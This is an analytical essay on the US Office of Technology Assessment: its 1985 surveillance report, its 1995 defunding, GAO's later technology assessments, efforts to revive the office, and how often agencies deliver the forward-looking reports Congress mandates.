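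The committee, however, traced the legislation to a 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the wiretap law covered e-mail. Kastenmeier introduced an early bill that October. He and Leahy introduced identical bills in September 1985, a month before OTA's report came out. House hearings on Kastenmeier's bill ran from that September until March 1986, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986), so the report arrived in time for members to use it.

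The final bill also had strong support from the Justice Department, partly because it lengthened the list of crimes for which investigators could get a wiretap order, and the ACLU, AT&T and IBM backed its principles. It would probably have passed without an assessment. OTA met all four tests of compliance here, but it contributed evidence for a bill that already existed.

### What the 1985 report foresaw and missed

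The report's best prediction was that mobile phones would become easier to track. At the time, a phone company could locate a caller only roughly, because each transmitter served a large area, or cell. Regan and her colleagues expected cells to shrink as the phones became popular, "allowing more precise tracking". They suggested requiring a court order before investigators could get the location records. Thirty years later, the Congressional Research Service (2015) was still discussing when phone companies had to hand over location data. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government generally needs a warrant for extended records of a phone's location.

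They were also right that the telephone network would become digital and that encryption would get cheaper and easier. They expected a system called the Integrated Services Digital Network to carry voice, data and video worldwide, but the internet came to do that instead. One of the few predictions with a date was that the price of a mobile phone would fall to $500 within five years. It came from a trade publication and had no probability attached.

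The biggest change Regan and her colleagues failed to foresee was that people would leave years of e-mail on companies' computers, often without paying anything. In 1985, e-mail companies kept copies of messages for billing and in case a customer lost one. Regan and her colleagues saw that these copies could reveal a great deal about a person, and that the customer might have no legal right to stop the company from disclosing them. They also discussed mailboxes on a company's computer, and thought that paying rent for one would strengthen the customer's claim to privacy.

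Congress made a similar assumption. The Senate committee noted that companies often kept copies for about three months, and the 1986 Act let the government obtain messages stored for 180 days or more with a subpoena instead of a warrant. That limit may have looked generous when companies deleted their copies after three months, but the subpoena rule now covers most of an ordinary person's old mail. Kerr argues in *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* that changes in internet technology have dramatically altered the assumptions behind the Act, and McCutcheon (2024) counts a decade of failed attempts to reform the rules on stored messages. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can't Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law*, the drafters could not have anticipated today's cheap and free cloud services.

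Congress could still have written a law that coped better with later technologies by adopting OTA's first option. That option would have required a court order based on probable cause to read a mailbox, whether the computer holding it belonged to the customer or the company, and however long the messages had been stored. OTA had not foreseen why this rule would hold up better. The company's backup copies, however, would have come under a looser standard borrowed from cable television law.

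### Looking ahead or answering requests?

The surveillance report mostly described a law that had already fallen behind technology. Companies were selling e-mail services, and the government had been taking applications for mobile phone licences since 1982. Many of the successes that Houghton listed in 1995 also concerned matters already before Congress. OTA worked on energy policy during the energy crisis, and took part in debates on the 1980 Energy Security Act, the Clean Air Act and the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. He credited one study of climate change with helping Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, which had already been written.

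OTA published a report on tanker safety and oil spills in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* accident. Between 1975 and 1980, its health analysts showed how little information supported decisions about medical technology. Houghton said this set the stage for what had become a booming health care assessment industry. He also claimed OTA's studies from 1985 to 1990 had made clear that the fall of the centrally planned economies was inevitable. This claim is harder to believe, because he made it after the Soviet Union had collapsed and gave no date or probability from the studies.

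The rules on requests led the office to focus on current issues, because committee chairs tend to ask about the bills and disputes in front of them. The director could propose longer-range studies, but he needed the board's approval and the money came out of the same budget. OTA produced some reports on possible future paths of science and technology, relying heavily on contractors. On this evidence, which comes largely from the office's admirers, OTA mostly assessed technologies already in use or close to it, and only occasionally looked decades ahead.

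### Criticisms and replies

Both supporters and critics of the office complained that it was slow. Some reports came out after Congress had made the decisions they were meant to inform. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that late reports might have had some intellectual value but did not help Congress do its job. In its early years, OTA had faced nearly the opposite complaint, that it produced too many short analyses. Later critics said it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

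OTA's defenders replied that reports were only one of its products. Staff also gave briefings, wrote memoranda and testified to committees, at the busiest times more than once a week. This answers part of the complaint, since committees could hear findings before publication, but those findings had not yet been through the outside review and board approval that gave a finished report its authority. A study that took 18 months could be ready for a bill only if OTA started well before work on the bill began, and OTA usually started when a committee asked.

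Conservatives accused the OTA of bias. Donald Lambro, a Washington reporter, wrote in a 1980 book that many of its studies concentrated on the concerns of Senator Edward Kennedy, a founding member of the board, and always agreed with his views. The most serious dispute was over a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. The paper also praised the office's independence and called its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Its main concern was studies that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

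OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, had asked three analysts to review the missile study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described the analysts as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that it had been clear to the office that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Both replies defend the study's conclusions, so they only partly answer a charge about motives. Better evidence on motives is that two Republican board members who had seen the work up close, Houghton and Senator Orrin Hatch, sponsored amendments in 1995 to keep the office's funding.

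Another complaint was that OTA answered mainly to the board, which limited its influence to a small group of members. Only 31 senators and representatives served on the board in the office's history. Houghton replied that OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. He was probably right about the committees, but members who were not chairs still had no right to request a study. That was a fault in the Act that OTA could not have fixed alone.

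Members also questioned whether anybody read the reports. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the office, passed on accusations from colleagues that the studies were mediocre and mostly ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Representative Morris Udall, then the board's chairman, testified that year that the office's usefulness was clear. The government's printing office sold 48,000 copies of OTA reports in 1980, but sales to the public are not evidence that Congress used them. The subcommittee also heard allegations of cost and time overruns on many contracts. OTA explained that it hired contractors early to help define a study, and that the work changed as the study took shape.

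The last complaint was about public input. Daddario, whose bill had led to OTA's creation, testified in 1977 that the Technology Assessment Advisory Council, a body of ten outsiders and two agency heads that advised the board, came from "a hurried effort" to involve the public and had an ill-defined role. One former employee called the charge that OTA lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Nearly 15,000 people took part in a 1975 study of offshore energy, and about 800 African farmers and herders in an evaluation of an American aid body.

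Those cases were unusual. Sources disagree on how many people usually took part. OTA's account of its methods gives nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants a year, while Houghton gave several hundred in most years and up to 1,500 in some. The surveillance study involved many outsiders, but nearly all took part as professionals or officials, even though the study concerned the privacy of everyone with a telephone. Fred Wood, who directed that study, later conceded that public participation could take a lot of time and still fall short of full balance. More of it would also have delayed the reports.

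## Why did Congress close the office and keep its law?

In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by giving it only enough money to shut down. Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, so the Act's duties are still law, with no office to perform them. Congress most likely closed OTA because a new Republican majority wanted to show it could cut Congress's own spending, and few members were willing to fight hard for the office. Some conservatives also distrusted it. Since 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken on part of OTA's work, though no statute orders it to.

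### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, after 40 years in the minority in the House. In June 1995 the House took up the bill that funds the legislative branch. The subcommittee that drafted it, chaired by Ron Packard of California, had left out money for OTA, which then cost $22 million a year.

Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, moved to put the money back. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a cheaper version, with $15 million and a new home inside the Congressional Research Service. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, the House accepted Houghton's changes by 228 to 201 and then rejected the amended proposal by a single vote, 213 to 214. Democrats charged that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote.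 After an uproar on the floor, the leaders agreed to hold the vote again. On June 22 the proposal passed by 220 to 204, a result printed in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). Republicans held the majority, so it could not have passed without some of them. (The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the transfer "was not passed", but the same history quotes a Senate committee objecting that the House had adopted it.)

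The Senate, however, refused to restore OTA's funding. Its Appropriations Committee had also dropped the office, and on July 20 four Democrats and two Republicans offered a floor amendment to restore $15 million. The amendment also required the Librarian of Congress to plan a merger of OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, moved to kill it, joined by Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat. The motion passed 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

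Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one text, and they chose the Senate's. According to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), in COSSA's newsletter for social scientists, they shared Reid's view that OTA was "a luxury". After that, members could only accept or reject the whole bill. The Senate passed it 94 to 4 (Los Angeles Times, 1995), so at least 39 of the 45 senators who had voted to save OTA also voted for the bill that ended it.

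President Clinton vetoed the bill on October 3 for a reason unrelated to OTA. He called it "a disciplined bill" but thought Congress should not settle its own budget before everyone else's. An identical bill became law on November 19, after the office had already closed. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) gives the closing date as September 29. The Congressional Research Service puts the shutdown funding at $3.6 million, but according to the Congressional Record, a member explaining the final bill to the House put it at $6.1 million.

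### What the 1995 law left in place

The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), put the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, in charge of OTA's records, computers and photocopiers when the office was abolished. He had until the end of the year to propose how to share them among the other support agencies. But the law did not repeal the 1972 Act. The U.S. Code (2001) still includes the Act's declaration that Congress must equip itself to understand technology, with a note below it headed "Termination of Office of Technology Assessment".

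Because the 1995 law uses the word "abolition", someone could argue that it ended the office for good, which would be harder to argue if Congress had simply provided no money. The Congressional Research Service considers the authorities still in force. It says Congress may be able to reopen OTA with an appropriation alone, though a statement of intent would be wise because of the 1995 wording. This is probably the better reading, since Congress provided for details as small as the office's photocopiers and could have added a line repealing the Act.

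It is harder to say why they didn't repeal the law. A repeal would have saved no money beyond the budget cut, and the chambers' rules are meant to keep changes in the law out of spending bills. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because the same bill contained provisions on severance pay and property. Most likely the opponents had what they wanted once the office lost its funding, and nobody had a reason to spend time on the statute.

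Some of the surviving duties belong to people who could still perform them. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate are supposed to appoint twelve members of Congress to OTA's board. That would cost almost nothing, but there has been no board since the 1995–96 Congress, and the House did not formally appoint its six members even then. The law also gives the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service seats on an advisory council that does not exist. With the office closed, nobody is left to write the report due each March 15 on the areas of technology that need study.

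### Did other agencies do the same work?

Packard's main argument was that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service had a science division, that GAO had "a science capability", and that Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or to private contractors. He conceded that OTA had "done a good job". His committee wrote that if Congress needed to keep any of OTA's functions, these other bodies should take them over. The complaint about duplication dated back at least to 1979, when Senator Jim Sasser passed on reports that OTA repeated studies by the other congressional agencies and by the National Science Foundation.

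OTA's defenders replied that the other agencies had different skills. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, described GAO as an organization of "auditors and accountants, not scientists", and said that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had served on OTA's board since 1987, said that only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering (quoted in Duffany 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). GAO had also relied on OTA for the technical side of its own studies. Inouye warned that the agencies expected to take over OTA's work would probably have their own budgets cut, and the same bill did cut GAO's.

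The Senate committee objected to moving OTA into the Congressional Research Service because the two differed so much in purpose, methods and management that a merger would "substantially harm" the research service. If that was true, the research service could hardly have been doing the same job as OTA, so it was odd that the committee still closed OTA.

Later events are better evidence than the speeches of whether other bodies were already producing the same studies. If they had been, the studies would have continued without OTA. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more work, but the requests soon returned to their earlier level. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service spread most of its science analysts among its other divisions. Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thinks this diluted its coverage of science policy, while the service's managers thought their advice became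 more comprehensive. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed.

So the claim was mostly wrong about OTA's main product, the long study that ended in options for legislation, but closer to the truth about information in general. One senator argued in the 1995 debate that Congress could get what it needed "from a whole series of sources", according to the Congressional Record, and members did have plenty. Jon Peha argued in 2006 that outside sources seldom suit Congress, partly because university research rarely arrives when Congress needs it or in a form its overworked staff can use. But Congress did not ask GAO for a trial assessment until 2001, six years after OTA closed, which suggests most members did not miss the long studies much.

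### Why this agency?

OTA's $22 million was only 1 per cent of a $2.2 billion bill, and closing it supplied about a ninth of the $200 million that Congress cut from its own budget. The spending ceiling did not force the closure. Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its limit, which was more than OTA's entire budget. Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of the money while keeping most of the staff.

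Congress therefore probably closed OTA partly for show. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls "short-term political symbolism" by far the main reason in a fact sheet. Packard said the bill would show the American people "that we can downsize", and shrinking an agency and moving it into a library would have made a weaker announcement than closing it. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede". The closure may have been a poor way to save money. Members who wanted to revive OTA claimed in 2025 that one of its studies, on computers at the Social Security Administration, had saved over $350 million, enough to run the office for about 16 years at its 1995 cost. But they were asking for money at the time, and nobody can be sure what the Social Security Administration would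 have spent without the study.

Others blame partisan hostility. Paul Glastris and Haley Sweetland Edwards wrote in the *Washington Monthly*, a liberal magazine, that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, "particularly despised the OTA", which had cast doubt on some conservative ideas. There is evidence for this. Packard told the House that the Speaker was strongly against Houghton's plan, and Senator Jesse Helms had called OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Gingrich had himself published a book about the future in 1984, *Window of Opportunity*, subtitled "A Blueprint for the Future", so he seems to have objected to this office, or to its cost, rather than to thinking about the future.

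But distrust doesn't fit the pattern of votes very well. Houghton, Grassley and Orrin Hatch, Republicans who had served on the office's board, all defended it. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, told the House that Congress needed "an objective, scholarly source of information". Reid, who helped close the office, was a Democrat. The critics' public case in 1995 was about duplication and cost, though members who thought OTA biased may have preferred the politer argument.

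A simpler explanation is that too few members depended on OTA. A backgrounder from the Center for Study of Responsive Law quotes Robert Filner, a historian of science who sat in the House at the time, as saying that Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA "didn't have much political support". A majority of the House did vote for OTA, but hardly anybody cared enough to hold up a bill for it. The limits on who could request a study help to explain this. After 40 years of Democratic control, all the House chairs who had ever asked for one were Democrats who had just lost their posts or had left earlier. The Congressional Research Service, which answers requests from every member's office, did not lose a comparable share of its work.

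The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral because it served a legislature in which power is divided among parties and committees, and taking sides would have endangered it. This worked for two decades. But a study that sets out everybody's options gives no faction much reason to defend the office that wrote it. Neutrality could protect OTA from an opponent who wanted revenge for a particular report, but it was little help against a majority looking for something to cut.

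The office had few committed users and Congress wanted a visible cut, which together explain most of what happened. Distrust probably helped determine which agency Congress closed, and it may have mattered a great deal to Gingrich. But it cannot have been decisive for the whole Congress, because Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and again in 2021 and 2022 and never restored the office's funding.

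### GAO's technology assessments

GAO returned to the work slowly. In 2001, House and Senate negotiators told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment and to report by June 15, 2002. Three senators suggested border control as the subject. With advice from 35 outside experts, GAO studied biometrics, the use of fingerprints, faces and other bodily features to identify people. It published its assessment in November 2002, five months after the deadline.

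GAO had produced 16 assessments by the end of 2019, a little under one a year, on subjects such as wildfires, climate engineering, nuclear reactors and artificial intelligence. It published none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014. A shortage of money was one reason, and Congress also made the work hard to start. In 2004 the Senate Appropriations Committee limited future assessments to those that had the support of the leaders of both chambers and dealt with issues of national scope. This was stricter than the rule for OTA, where a single committee chair could at least request an assessment. In 2007 the same committee decided against a separate office for technology assessment "owing to budget constraints", and Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for the work.

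Congress has never given GAO a statutory duty to assess technology. It has instead instructed GAO through the reports that accompany spending bills, and those reports normally lack the force of law. As a result, GAO does the work, but the 1972 Act assigns the duty to an office with no staff.

GAO's technology assessment work grew after 2018, when Congress told the agency to plan a more prominent science office. In January 2019 GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which began with 49 staff and planned to reach 70 within the year and perhaps 140 later, if Congress asked for enough work. In September 2025 GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year. It also writes short explainers for members, including a two-page one on AI agents. In November 2024 it issued a report on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within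 ten years, and it plans to issue one every year. This report comes closest, of all GAO's products, to the "early indications" that the 1972 Act calls for.

Critics doubt that an audit agency can replace OTA. The *Washington Post* argued in 2018, before the new team grew, that GAO had a culture of audits and investigations and lacked a large permanent staff of subject experts. Will Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank, complained the same year that GAO's reports contained few policy options. He thought that more money and clearer direction from Congress could fix this. A 2019 review found another weakness. The science team's staff also audit federal science programmes, and several people told the reviewers that nothing guaranteed enough time for the assessments.

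### The 2019 review

The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that studies how government works, conducted the review. In 2018 Congress had ordered the Congressional Research Service to commission it. The reviewers had to find out what scientific advice members already had, whether Congress needed a separate body to provide more, and whether such a body would duplicate existing services.

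Much of the review dealt with Congress's ability to use advice. Committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63 per cent between the 1979-80 and 2015-16 Congresses. Staff in members' own offices were spending more of their time on letters and e-mail from constituents. The reviewers recommended a stronger science team at GAO, faster advice from the Congressional Research Service and a new congressional science adviser. The adviser would help committees hire specialists and would scan for developments that Congress might have to deal with later. A study by Harvard's Belfer Center that year reached a similar diagnosis, describing Congress as "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and identifying the main problem as the gap between the information it receives and the amount it can absorb.

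If that is correct, reopening OTA would help less than its supporters expect. Congress had lost many of the staff who had time to read long reports.

But the reviewers never examined whether to reopen OTA. They had defined their task to include whether Congress needed a separate body "such as the former Office of Technology Assessment", then left the option out because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. Michael McCord, a member of the panel, told a House committee that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that", and that it was doubtful whether support for a new OTA would last. He added that the panel did not think reopening it was a terrible idea. McCord had a fair point about politics, but the omission was strange, because Congress had ordered the review after hearing requests to restore OTA's funding, and members who wanted to know whether the old office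 was worth having got no answer.

Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman, who worked for two groups that wanted more expertise in Congress, welcomed the diagnosis but found the proposed adviser's office too vague. They asked how the office would choose its topics, who would oversee it, and whether it was the right place for horizon scanning.

### Attempts to reopen the office

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorize $20 million a year for OTA. The first had 87 cosponsors, but neither got beyond a subcommittee. OTA did not strictly need a new authorization because the 1972 Act was still law, and supporters later sought funding through the spending bills. The Congressional Research Service lists most of these attempts. AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reports the 2004 vote, and Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t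 Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports the 2018 vote.

| Year | Proposal in the House | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Holt's amendment to rebuild some of OTA's capacity | Rejected, 115 to 252 |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments for $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | Amendment by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, for $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 | Takano's amendment for $2.5 million | Rejected |
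| 2018 | Takano's amendment to reopen OTA | Rejected, 195 to 217 |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's own spending bill | Passed the House, left out of the final act |

Support in the recorded votes rose from 31 per cent in 2004 to 47 per cent in 2018, but the 2018 vote was largely along party lines, unlike in 1995. OTA had lost most of its Republican supporters, and its future came to depend on which party held the House.

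After Democrats won the House in 2018, its appropriations committee put $6 million for OTA into the fiscal 2020 bill, less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget after inflation. The committee wanted OTA to complement GAO's science work and mentioned cryptocurrencies, gene editing and artificial intelligence as subjects. The Republican-controlled Senate removed the money, according to Duffany, who writes for an organization that campaigns for OTA's return. The final act of December 2019 included no money for the office. A House committee on modernizing Congress also recommended an improved OTA, but the House left that out of the resolution it passed in March 2020 to adopt the committee's recommendations.

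Takano also tried to fix the old Act. His 2019 bill would have let any member request a study, allowed staff to give quick advice without the board's approval and renamed the body the Congressional Office of Technology. Those changes addressed complaints that OTA was slow and served too few people. The bill had 51 cosponsors, one of them a Republican, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a nearly identical one in the Senate. Takano's bill had 31 cosponsors in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that. Hostility alone doesn't easily explain the drop, because Democrats held both chambers when the bill had 31 cosponsors. GAO's growing science team may have made reviving OTA seem less urgent.

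In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for OTA in the fiscal 2026 budget. In June, however, the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", an accusation much like the one OTA had faced in the 1980s.

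Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, told the committee that his first steps would be to stop all work that committees had requested, move the staff to work that the law requires, end technical assistance to members and curtail investment in science and technology. A statutory duty therefore helps protect work in an agency that still has some money. The required audits would have continued with fewer people, while the technology assessments, which rest mostly on requests and committee reports, would have been among the first work cut.

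The cut did not become law. The spending act that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 kept GAO's fiscal 2026 budget at roughly its previous level and included no money for OTA.

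## What happens when legislatures order the executive to look ahead?

The legislature usually gets a report, often late, and the agency seldom faces consequences for the delay. In one US count from the late 1970s, half the reports reached Congress more than 180 days after their legal deadline. Orders to study the future have had similar results. Responsibility for the five-year outlook moved from the White House science office to another agency, and the first federal assessment of catastrophic risks came out about ten months late. Reports are most likely to affect a decision when somebody needs them for their own work, such as preparing a budget.

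### How many reports come late or never

In 1980 Representative John Anderson asked GAO whether agencies habitually missed their deadlines for reports to Congress. GAO's *Using Congressional Reporting Requirements in the Budget Process* (1980) compared the due dates and arrival dates of 1,132 reports for fiscal year 1979.

| Days late | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 246 | 22% |
| 31 to 90 | 125 | 11% |
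| 91 to 180 | 195 | 17% |
| 181 to 360 | 566 | 50% |

The first row combines reports that arrived on time with those up to a month late, so the count doesn't show how many agencies met the deadline. It may also make agencies look more punctual than they were, because a report that never arrived would have no date to compare with the deadline.

GAO thought agencies were late partly because nobody kept track. The Clerk of the House recorded arrival dates only for reports addressed to the Speaker. GAO's own list included reports addressed to committees but not their arrival dates. A year later, GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that nobody followed up on late reports or checked whether Congress used the ones it received.

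Record-keeping has improved less than one might expect. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service still knew of no complete inventory of reporting requirements, though it had found more than 3,000 new ones in the laws of a single two-year Congress. In December 2022 Congress ordered agencies to deposit their mandated reports with the Government Publishing Office (GPO). The resulting website put them in one public place for the first time, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports Submitted by Agencies Now Available*.

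The Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA* (2026), a set of slides by a group that promotes open congressional data, compares that website with the Clerk's annual list of reports owed. The list had 3,297 entries and the website had 1,057 reports. The coalition could match only 266 of the entries, about 8 per cent, to at least one report on the website.

Agencies may have sent Congress some of the other 92 per cent without depositing them. Deposits began only in October 2023, and the deposit law exempts some reports to committees. The matching relied partly on a language model, and an early version of the software missed six pages of the Clerk's list, which held 47 entries, including every report owed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Clerk's list is also incomplete. About 37 per cent of the deposited reports matched nothing on it, among them the Department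 of Education's annual *Condition of Education*. So 46 years after Anderson's question, nobody can tell Congress how many of the reports it ordered have not arrived.

### From enactment to delivery

GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) describes how the Pentagon handles reporting requirements. By the department's count, Congress gave it 513 new requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, or nearly four a day. Since the report, Congress has also given the department a duty concerning artificial general intelligence.

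Staff in the department's legislative affairs office first have to find the reporting requirements. They read through new laws and committee reports, enter each requirement into a database with its legal citation and due date, and assign it to an office. Officials told GAO that this takes three to six months, so a report due six months after enactment could be due by the time the office responsible receives the assignment. Many offices avoid the delay by searching the laws themselves, which takes days or weeks.

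The offices then argue about who should do the work. One told GAO that more than 90 per cent of its assignments were correct, but three others typically contested at least a tenth of theirs, including one that contested between a quarter and a half. Officials blamed ambiguous wording in the legislation and uncertainty about which office was best suited to respond. A duty to study a future technology is likely to cause similar disputes, because several offices will have some claim to the subject and possibly none will have staff for it.

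After a Pentagon office writes a report, others review it and a senior official signs it. Until the pandemic, most reports went to Congress on paper. The legislative affairs office marks a requirement as complete only when it has the covering letter, so its database can list a report as overdue even after Congress has received it. When a report is actually late, the responsible office decides whether to send an interim one. About two-thirds of the active requirements had no fixed due date because their deadlines depended on another event. The Pentagon did not consistently track whether reports were on time, and officials said that interest in tracking this varied with the leadership.

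### When a deadline passes

Legislative orders to look ahead usually have little effect. The Department of Homeland Security must review the national homeland security strategy every four years, starting in fiscal 2009, and report the result to Congress. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) compares the deadlines with the dates of the reports.

| Deadline | Report issued |
|---|---|
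| December 31, 2009 | February 2010 |
| December 31, 2013 | June 2014 |
| December 31, 2017 | None |
| December 31, 2021 | April 2023 |

The department skipped one round and wrote a new strategic plan without the review that was supposed to come first. GAO had made four recommendations for improving the next review, and closed them as not implemented when no review appeared. The 2023 review did not fully meet 10 of the law's 21 requirements, including those on ranking the department's missions and providing a budget plan for them. Officials could not explain why, because they had kept few records of how they conducted it.

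Congress responded in December 2022 by moving the deadline for later reports from the end of the year to 60 days after the president submits the budget. The new deadline may be more realistic, but the law added no consequences for the department if it misses it.

### Reports that agencies wanted to stop writing

The executive sometimes asks to be released from reporting duties. A 1995 law required the president's budget to include a list of reports considered unnecessary or wasteful. The Office of Management and Budget's *Identification of Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports*, the list for fiscal 1997, has more than 400 entries. The information came from the agencies that had to write the reports, so it isn't neutral evidence of which ones Congress needed. It is better evidence of what the agencies had failed to do, because they had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

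A 1976 law required the Department of Agriculture to assess how well a programme was helping farmers sell directly to consumers. The assessment needed a survey of farmers and farmers' markets, and the department last published one in February 1982. It stopped because the survey received no funding, but the duty remained for at least another 14 years. The department had also never written a report on sugar import quotas, which it considered a low priority.

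The Department of Commerce had not submitted its long-range plan for public broadcasting facilities since 1982. It explained that the first plan had been useful but had created no demand for annual updates. That is a fair reason to update the plan less often, but not to stop for 14 years.

The Department of Energy's entries include a study, ordered by Congress in 1992, of how electric utilities might invest in, sell, lease or recharge electric car batteries. The department wanted to drop it, arguing that utilities and carmakers were already working on the subject and that a separate federal study would add nothing meaningful. Congress would then have had to rely on the industry's view of what role it should play, the kind of dependence that led Congress to create OTA.

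The department had a better case on its five-year plan for electric vehicles. It had submitted the first plan in March 1994 and wanted to update it every two years instead of annually, because the programmes changed slowly and each plan was expensive to prepare and approve. For steel and aluminium research, it suggested that informal briefings of congressional staff might be more useful and up to date than an annual written report.

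### The five-year outlook

The U.S. Congress's *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976* created the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House's science office. Within its first year, the office had to identify problems and opportunities in science and technology that would need special attention over the next five years, and it then had to revise this outlook annually so that it always covered the next five years. The act required the outlook only "to the extent practicable" and within the limits of the office's knowledge and resources, which gave the office some excuse for doing less.

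The drafters wanted the outlook to influence spending. The office's director had to consult other agencies and the president's budget staff so that agencies would consider possible responses to each problem when they prepared their budgets and legislative proposals. The Act required the president to send Congress an annual report that drew on the outlook, beginning on February 15, 1978, but did not require the office to send Congress the outlook itself.

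President Carter's reorganization of 1977 moved formal responsibility for both documents from the science office to the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds research. According to GAO's *The Office Of Science And Technology Policy* (1980), the foundation thought it got too little guidance from the White House in preparing them. The National Academy of Sciences published its contribution to the first outlook in 1979, and the foundation published the outlook in 1980, about three years after the Act's original deadline.

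Frank Press, who ran the science office, had about 15 professional staff and a budget of about $3 million. He believed that if the office mainly analysed science and wrote reports, it would cease to exist, at least as part of the president's staff. He therefore concentrated on decisions that the president had to make, and the office was perhaps most active in the annual research budget. Press was probably right about how to keep his influence. But the 1976 Act had assigned the outlook to an office with access to the budget, and after 1977 the outlook's main author was an agency with much less access.

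The same reorganization gave the science office another duty, which it declined to perform. The 1976 Act had created a presidential committee to survey the whole federal science effort within two years, including the need for better technology assessment and long-range planning. Carter abolished the committee after three meetings, and the survey passed to the science office without extra staff or money. As of September 1980, the office had no plan to write it. Its officials thought broad reports were less effective than work on specific, current problems. They gave GAO a list of the office's activities, sorted under the survey's 13 headings, and argued that these activities fulfilled their mandate.

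GAO recommended that the office either write the survey or propose a law to relieve it of the duty. Asking for a repeal would have been more honest, and it would have forced Congress to decide whether it still wanted the survey and, if so, who else could write it.

Congress cut back the outlook in December 1982, replacing it with a combined science and technology report and outlook due in odd-numbered years, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Under *42 USC 6615*, the director of the science office was again responsible, with the National Science Foundation's cooperation, and had to deliver the report to the president by January 15 for submission to Congress. The first required item was a statement of the president's current policy for maintaining American leadership in science. A report that must open with the president's policy is less likely to warn of problems that policy will cause.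 Congress rewrote the section again in August 2022.

The outlook therefore passes two of the four tests of compliance, since the office existed and the product appeared. It was late, and whether it influenced any decision is unknown. GAO did not review the outlook's contents.

### The catastrophic-risk assessment

The December 2022 defence act that moved the deadline for the homeland security review also gave the Department of Homeland Security a new and harder foresight duty. One part of the act, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilization or cause human extinction. Under the U.S. Code, the first report to four congressional committees was due by December 23, 2023, and later ones are due every ten years.

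The Act requires the report to include experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. It also asks for estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible". Few other foresight duties require anything so close to a forecast. Nobody could properly score a one-in-a-thousand estimate in 2053, but the second report could at least compare its figures with those in the first and explain any change.

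The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have set up an interagency committee to identify and report on the risks. The final Act instead has the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA coordinate the assessment. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND, a policy research organization, runs for the department. The Act was easier to comply with because it didn't require a permanent body, but whoever writes the next edition, in about 2033, may have to begin without anyone who worked on this one.

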